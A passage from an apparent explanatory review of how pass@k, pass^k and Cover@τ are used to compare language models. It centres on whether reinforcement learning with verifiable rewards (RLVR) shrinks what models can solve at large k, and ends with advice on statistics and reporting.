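| Trained model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Lead at k = 128 | Proven crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
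| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | no |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | no |

The crossover therefore occurs for two models, but RLVR does not always produce it. The gap is also small, and at k = 128 the base models solve only about 22 more of the 1,060 problems than their RLVR-trained versions.

It is too early to conclude that larger models avoid it, because the 7-billion-parameter models also had a different base and different training, and there are only two models of each size. Skywork had already lost its lead by k = 128, although the limit cut off more of its attempts than its base model's, which put it at a disadvantage.

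### The problems that a trained model loses

Yang found that problems with the same p before RLVR can have very different p afterwards. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. If p had stayed at 14/128 for the second problem, the chance of 128 failures in a row would be less than one in a million. A common explanation of the crossover, that RLVR raises p on easier problems and lowers it on the hardest ones, does not account for this difference because it implies that p before training determines p afterwards.

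This divergence can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose two problems both start with p = 0.01, and training raises one to 0.1 and lowers the other to 0.0001. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 5%. Average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%, because the first problem gains only 8 points and the second loses 90. If both had risen to 0.05, pass@256 would have been almost 100%.

Yang fitted a statistical model to the results and replaced the outcomes at each starting p with their average. This removed ProRL's crossover on the 1,060 problems and moved DeepScaleR's from k = 23 to k = 51. On average, training helped on hard problems too, and the loss at large k came from the spread around that average.

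DeepScaleR and ProRL both failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems, 3.1% of the total, that their base model had solved at least once. They solved 12 and 11 problems, respectively, that the base had not. Without the 33 lost problems, both trained models would beat the base at k = 128, but this is necessarily true because removing every loss leaves only the gains. The comparison therefore measures the size of the loss without explaining it.

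Chance also accounts for some of the 33. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once. DeepScaleR failed every attempt on 59% of these, and ProRL failed every attempt on 44%. If the chance of solving such a problem were 1/128 per attempt and training didn't change it, 128 new attempts would all fail 37% of the time.

The wrong answers are better evidence that training changed something. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the attempts on the lost problems, compared with 32% on problems of similar difficulty that the models could still solve. In half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common wrong answer. Over 99% of the attempts ended normally with an answer, and Yang found no correct answers that the checker had missed. Yang calls the lost problems "locked" because the trained model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

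In an earlier run with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL had lost 22 problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Yang then took nine persistently locked problems and, for each, gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution by the base model to continue. ProRL failed all 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and succeeded in only 44 of 256 when given 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution.

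On one locked problem, reaching the correct answer of 179/250 requires recognizing that some regions overlap. ProRL's output included this step, but then expressed doubt about it and returned to the simpler calculation. Of 128 attempts, 125 ended with the wrong answer, 89/125.

### Up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in their base model, training data and length of training. To isolate the effect of the training method, Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO, the most common form of RLVR, and differed in the number of attempts per group or the strength of the penalty that held the model close to its base. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce reference solutions to 1,405 problems.

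Yang tested the models on 3,000 other problems, with 256 attempts at each, and then gave them 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest. The remaining 2,300 were so easy that more attempts could hardly change the result.

| Training | First k behind the base model | Lead at k = 4,096, in points | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
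| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

All four GRPO models were still behind at k = 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, but their uncertainty bands include zero, so the data do not prove that any of them was worse at that k. Only the version with groups of eight had a proven crossover, somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791, after leading by 23 points at k = 1.

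The fine-tuned model gained only 12 points at k = 1 but stayed ahead of the base model throughout. It also kept more variety than the GRPO model, averaging 8.6 different answers per problem in a separate test, compared with about 4 for GRPO and 18 for the base model. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation, where the training data also contained solutions that the base model had not written itself.

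These runs lasted only 100 to 132 updates, 17 to 30 times fewer than DeepScaleR or ProRL used. A crossover can therefore appear early in training, but these runs cannot show what happens later.

### When does a better first try have a price?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, asks when a loss is unavoidable. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies that it shares across problems. If it uses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj, then

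p_x = Σ_j w_j × q_xj.

Training multiplies the weight of each strategy by e^(τ f_j), then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The term f_j is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, and τ grows with the length of training. This shifts weight toward strategies that work on many problems and away from the others.

According to the theorem, if each strategy can solve at least one problem that no other strategy can, any update that raises pass@1 must lower p on at least one problem. If, in addition, the problems with the lowest p can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1, the trained model's pass@k must fall below the base model's at some large k.

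Suppose strategy A solves nine out of ten problems and strategy B solves only the tenth. The base model uses A 95% of the time and B 5%. Training moves this to 99.9% and 0.1%:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| p for the first nine problems | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| p for the tenth problem | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Pass@1 | 86.0% | 89.9% |
| Pass@100 | 99.9% | 91.0% |

If the model also has a strategy C that solves all ten problems, moving weight from A and B to C raises p on every problem, so the curves do not cross. The first condition fails in this case because neither A nor B is the only way to solve any problem. If only the second condition fails, at least one problem still gets harder, but the curves need not cross.

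Liu concludes in the abstract that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Liu's theoretical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it excludes the possibility of learning a new one. Liu did not train any language models or test whether the theorem's conditions hold for real ones. The theorem does give a precise reason why a crossover could occur in one language model and not in another.

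### Rare solutions that training never samples

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks for the loss among "boundary" problems, which the base model rarely solves in one attempt but has a good chance of solving at least once in 256. Zhou defines these as problems where the base model's success rate per attempt, p, is between about 0.002 and 0.1. With p = 0.01, a training group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Such a group gives the usual form of GRPO no training signal, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. Those updates may make the correct solution even rarer before training samples and rewards it.

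Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with GRPO. On Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between the three runs. On MATH-500, the trained model was still ahead of the base model at k = 256.

Zhou reports much larger losses on boundary problems, but the figures are hard to reconcile. One table gives an average of 654 lost boundary problems, while another gives 201 losses across all problems. Since boundary problems are a subset of all problems, the two counts must cover different problems or use different definitions. Zhou does not explain the difference.

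The proposed remedy draws eight attempts from the base model for each training problem. If at least one succeeds, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If all eight fail, a penalty keeps the model's behaviour on that problem close to the base model's. Across three runs, this raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, and the trained model scored above the base model at every k tested. Liu suggests this is because the crossover may have moved beyond k = 256, which these data cannot rule out.

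Zhou protects problems the model has not solved from ordinary training, while Chen, Zheng and colleagues train on those problems most and leave out the ones the model already solves often. Both methods avoided the loss at k = 256 in their own tests. Stopping early also helped in both studies. In a single run by Zhou, GRPO had already reached a pass@1 of 25.0% after 300 of its 1,000 updates. Its pass@256 was 70.2% at that point and 68.4% at the end.

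## How should two models be compared with pass@k?

Crossovers are not peculiar to reinforcement learning. Any two models can swap places as k grows if one is reliable on some problems and the other succeeds occasionally on more of them. Suppose models A and B have these chances of solving three problems on a single attempt:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
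| Model B | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Averaging over the three problems gives their pass@k:

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.4% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 11 | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| 100 | 69.8% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Model A leads by 40 points with one attempt, but model B overtakes it at 11 attempts. A solves problems 2 and 3 almost immediately and then gains very little, because it succeeds on problem 1 only once in 1,000 attempts on average. B is unreliable on all three problems but nearly always solves them within 100 attempts. With 10,000 attempts, the models are tied.

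Both rankings are valid, but for different uses. A is better for someone who will use the first answer, and B is better for someone who can make 100 attempts and check them all. A user with a checker can also combine the models. With 11 attempts per problem, two by A and nine by B would solve 78% of problems on average, more than either model would solve with all 11.

Similar reversals occur in practice. In 2024, Wang and colleagues, who developed the planning method for programming problems, tested five models on LiveCodeBench. The reasoning model o1-mini was far ahead with one attempt and with 200. Among the other four, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had the highest pass@1 at 41.4%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 41.3%. With 200 attempts, GPT-4o came first of the four at 60.6% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came last at 53.2%.

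### Which metric suits which use?

Pass@1 suits a chatbot, whose user usually reads one answer. Pass@k suits tasks where attempts take little compute and a checker reliably rejects wrong answers, such as formal proofs. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits work where every run has to succeed, such as handling customer refunds.

For a single problem with success rate p per attempt, pass^k is p^k. If p is 0.9, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. With c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the fraction of k-attempt subsets that contain only successes. Eighteen successes in 20 attempts give an estimated pass^8 of 35%, whereas substituting the observed rate of 0.9 into p^k gives 43%. On average, this substitution overestimates pass^k and the equivalent one for pass@k underestimates it, so using both makes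 a model look more consistent than it is.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model made 20 attempts per task. An attempt passed only if it left the database in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

Claude Opus 5 had the best pass@1, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. If its chance of success were 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.03%, so it must solve nearly half the tasks almost every time. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B was 15 points behind on pass@1, at 51.7%, but 37 points behind on pass^20, at 10.9%. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 78% of all tasks.

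A high pass@20 is of limited use for such work because a failed attempt may already have changed the wrong customer's record. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after making changes, so a user might not know anything had gone wrong.

### Humanity's First Exam

The gap between solving a question once and solving it every time can be large even when the question is very easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variations.

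The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly with one attempt, and they succeeded at least once in every family (a family pass@4 of 100%). When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variations, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between these two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4% on the stricter score.

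Some gap is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time on every prompt gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of questions also widened the gap, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore measure performance on known weak spots and probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions in general. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection may have favoured OpenAI's models if models from the same company share weaknesses.

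Pass^k separates models well on easy problems. If one model solves every problem 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, both have a pass@4 of practically 100%, but their pass^4 scores are 92% and 81%. Pass@k separates models better on hard problems. If one model's chance of success per attempt is 0.001 and the other's is 0.003, pass^4 is practically zero for both, while pass@256 is 23% and 54%.

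### Cover@τ: how many problems clear a threshold?

All these metrics summarize how p varies across the problems, and Cover@τ shows this directly. *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which p is at least τ (tau). In the example above, Cover@0.5 is 67% for model A, which solves two of the three problems more than half the time, and 0% for model B.

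Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For one problem, the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The function is zero at p = 0, so we can recover it by adding up the slope from 0 to p:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ, with τ running from 0 to p.

We can also let τ run all the way to 1 and multiply by a factor that is 1 when p is at least τ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the problems, this factor becomes the share of problems with p at least τ, which is Cover@τ. Therefore

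pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) add up to 1. For k = 1 they are equal, so pass@1 is simply the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves to very low thresholds:

| k | Half the weight is on thresholds below | 95% of the weight is on thresholds below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 0.030 |
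| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0030 |

At k = 100, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time scores almost the same on it as one that solves it 95% of the time. The score depends mainly on how many problems a model solves at least occasionally.

This explains the crossover between A and B. B has the higher Cover@τ only for thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05, where it covers all three problems and A covers two. These thresholds receive 5% of the weight in pass@k at k = 1, 42% at k = 11 and 90% at k = 100. By the same reasoning applied to p^k, pass^k is also an average of Cover@τ, with weight kτ^(k−1), which is concentrated near τ = 1.

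If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k cannot be lower for any k. But a model can match or beat another's pass@k at every k and still have a lower Cover@τ at some thresholds. Dragoi and colleagues give the example of one model that solves every problem half the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, and the first has a higher pass@k for every larger k. At any threshold above 0.5, though, the first covers no problems and the second covers half.

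They also compared reinforcement-learning methods, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, they trained the models on simple equations and multiplying polynomials, then tested them on integrals:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
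| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |

GRPO leads on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but on Cover@0.8 it is at least 7 points behind KL-Cov and PPO. On a second benchmark, KL-Cov ranks first on every measure, while GSPO ranks fifth on Cover@0.2 and second on Cover@0.8. These scores have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A threshold can also filter out lucky guesses. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, the base model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. On a harder version of the set, its pass@k was well above that of the trained models at large k, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 0.025.

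Estimating Cover@τ takes enough attempts per problem to tell whether p, the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, is above or below τ. With ten attempts and τ = 0.2, a problem with p = 0.15 has a 46% chance of being wrongly counted as covered. The right τ depends on how the model will be used. With a proof checker, a user needs only one correct proof, but a theorem that the model proves once in 100 attempts would not count as covered at τ = 0.2.

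### Equal conditions and equal cost

In a fair comparison, both models get the same problems, prompts, tools and checker. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares agents before and after training this way, with the same prompt templates, temperature, interaction budget and number of attempts.

Using the same temperature for both models is not always fair, because they may do best at different ones, and the best temperature for pass@1 may be wrong for pass@100. Researchers can instead try the same range of temperatures for each model on problems outside the test set, then use the best setting for the chosen k. Wang and colleagues tried 13 temperatures between 0 and 1.2 in their programming experiments. Trying many settings on the test problems would inflate the scores, especially for whichever model got more trials. Both models should also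 have the same token limit, and researchers should report how many attempts it cut off, since the limit can create or hide a crossover between the models' pass@k curves.

Comparing two models at the same k is fair only if their attempts cost about the same. On the FATE-M set of *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra theorems for models to prove in Lean, OpenAI's o3 proved 24.8% of the theorems with one attempt at each. Claude Sonnet 4 proved 11.6% with one attempt, 22.6% with four and 29.0% with eight. For the price of one o3 attempt, Claude would therefore prove more theorems if its attempts cost an eighth as much, but fewer if they cost a quarter as much.

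For open models, *FATE* also compares scores at equal computation, estimated as model size × average attempt length × number of attempts. Companies such as OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so price is a more practical measure for them.

Cost matters even more when the methods differ. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares independent attempts at competitive programming problems with agents that use tools and refine their programs. With o3, independent attempts solved more problems than agents for the same money, and also did better with the same number of model calls.

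When the budget covers a whole collection of problems, it also matters when a model moves on to the next one. Meir and colleagues define coverage@cost as the average number of different problems solved with a total of t attempts. If a model stays with each problem until it solves it, coverage@cost follows from pass@k. Writing F(j) for pass@j, with F(0) = 0, and N(t) for coverage@cost,

N(t) = F(t) + Σ N(t − j) × [F(j) − F(j − 1)], with j running from 1 to t.

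The term in square brackets is the chance that the first problem takes exactly j attempts, which leaves t − j for the others.

In a large collection with equal numbers of the three problem types in the opening example, A makes an average of 334 attempts per solved problem under this policy, nearly all of them on problems like the first. B makes 11. If both models instead move to a new problem after every failure, the ranking reverses, with A averaging 1.9 attempts per solved problem and B averaging 7.5.

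### Results by difficulty

An average can hide where each model is strong, so it helps to report results separately for easy, medium and hard problems. The problems should be sorted using results from a third model or a separate batch of attempts, because a hard group made up of one model's failures would favour the other, as with the selected problems in MATH-Beyond.

Grouping problems by subject is also useful. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A buyer who only needs a model for text would learn little from the overall score.

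### How certain is the difference?

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in a model's average score. Each attempt may succeed or fail by chance, and the benchmark contains only some of the problems it could have contained. With M problems and n attempts at each, the variance of the average pass@1 is

v/M + q/(n × M),

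where v is the variance of p across problems and q is the average of p × (1 − p). More attempts per problem shrink only the second term, while more problems shrink both.

Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 attempts at each of 20 problems, with each problem's success probability p drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average score is 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as coming from 400 separate problems would give a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too small. With unlimited attempts at the same 20 problems, the formula would still give a standard error of about 6.5 points.

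A small benchmark of hard problems may not rank models reliably. In *Riemann-Bench*, Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) ran each model 100 times on each of 25 research-level mathematics problems. The best models of early 2026 scored 6% and the weakest 2%. Each problem is worth 4 points, so the whole range could come from a single problem that some models always solve and others never do. If a model that scores 6% has a 6% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, the standard error of its score is 0.5 points. If it always solves some problems and never solves the rest, the standard error is nearly 5 points.

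Those 5 points come entirely from the choice of problems, so they matter only for claims about research mathematics in general. No formula can correct for an unrepresentative set of problems.

When two models attempt the same problems, the comparison should start from the difference between their scores on each problem. Milletarì and Kundu did this for Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning, using the business tasks of Li and colleagues. On 104 booking tasks, pass@1 rose from 53.4% to 62.7%. Each score has a standard error of more than 3 points, but they report a standard error of only 1.1 points for the gain.

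The 1.1 points match what the randomness of 20 attempts per task would produce alone, so they apply only to these 104 tasks. For booking tasks in general, the results by task are more informative. The model improved on 62 tasks, got worse on 24 and stayed the same on 18. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times, so the improvement very probably extends to similar tasks.

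Across all 507 tasks, the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from chance, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. Training therefore made the model more consistent but did not clearly change how many tasks it could solve at least once.

The same approach works for pass@k. One estimates pass@k for each problem, subtracts one model's value from the other's, and uses the spread of the differences to estimate the uncertainty. Claiming that the two models' pass@k curves cross requires a confidence band that holds over the whole range of k, like the ones Yang used. Very hard problems need extra care, because a model with no successes has an estimated standard error of zero even though its true success probability may well be above zero.

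### Small k or large k?

Le and colleagues prefer a k of at most 32, partly to limit lucky guesses. They also argue that larger values make models harder to tell apart. The example of A and B supports this, since both reach 100% by 10,000 attempts. A small k is also closer to the number of attempts most users would pay for.

A large k can reveal differences on very hard problems that a small k cannot. If p is 0.001 for one model and 0.01 for another, their pass@8 scores are 0.8% and 7.7%, while their pass@128 scores are 12% and 72%. When a proof checker is available, lucky guesses are mostly not a concern, so k can be as large as the budget allows. With an answer key, k should stay small enough that guesses and checker errors contribute little to the score.

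Researchers sometimes use a different k for different benchmarks. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses k = 128 for three competitions with 30 or 83 problems each, and k = 16 for two easier benchmarks with 500 problems each. Difficulty is a good reason to raise k, but more attempts per problem cannot make up for having only 30 problems.

*Guided-RLVR* also sets the number of attempts n equal to k, so each problem's estimate can only be 0 or 1. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends setting n to two to four times k. If k is fairly large and a problem has a 50% chance of being solved within k attempts, the standard error of its estimate is 50 percentage points with n = k, about 32 with n = 2k and about 22 with n = 4k.

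Researchers have little reason to publish only one value of pass@k, since the same n attempts give it for every k up to n. A headline figure still needs a single k, which they should choose before seeing the results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability in use and pass@k for claims about what a model can do. It warns against switching between them without saying so. For example, a developer who trained a model to give better first answers should not defend it with a gain in pass@64.

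### What to report

A report of pass@k should state:

- the number of problems, the attempts per problem and the estimator
- the number of successes on each problem, from which readers can calculate pass@k, pass^k and Cover@τ themselves
- the prompt, tools, temperature and token limit for each model, and the share of attempts that the limit cut off
- whether every attempt started fresh, with no feedback or changed files from earlier ones
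- how the checker works, how often it makes mistakes, and what guessing alone would score at the same k
- how the researchers chose the problems, and which ones they know or suspect to be faulty
- the cost of an attempt for each model
- the whole curve from k = 1 to the largest k, with the reason for the headline value
- an interval for the difference between the models, and whether it covers only these problems or others of the same kind
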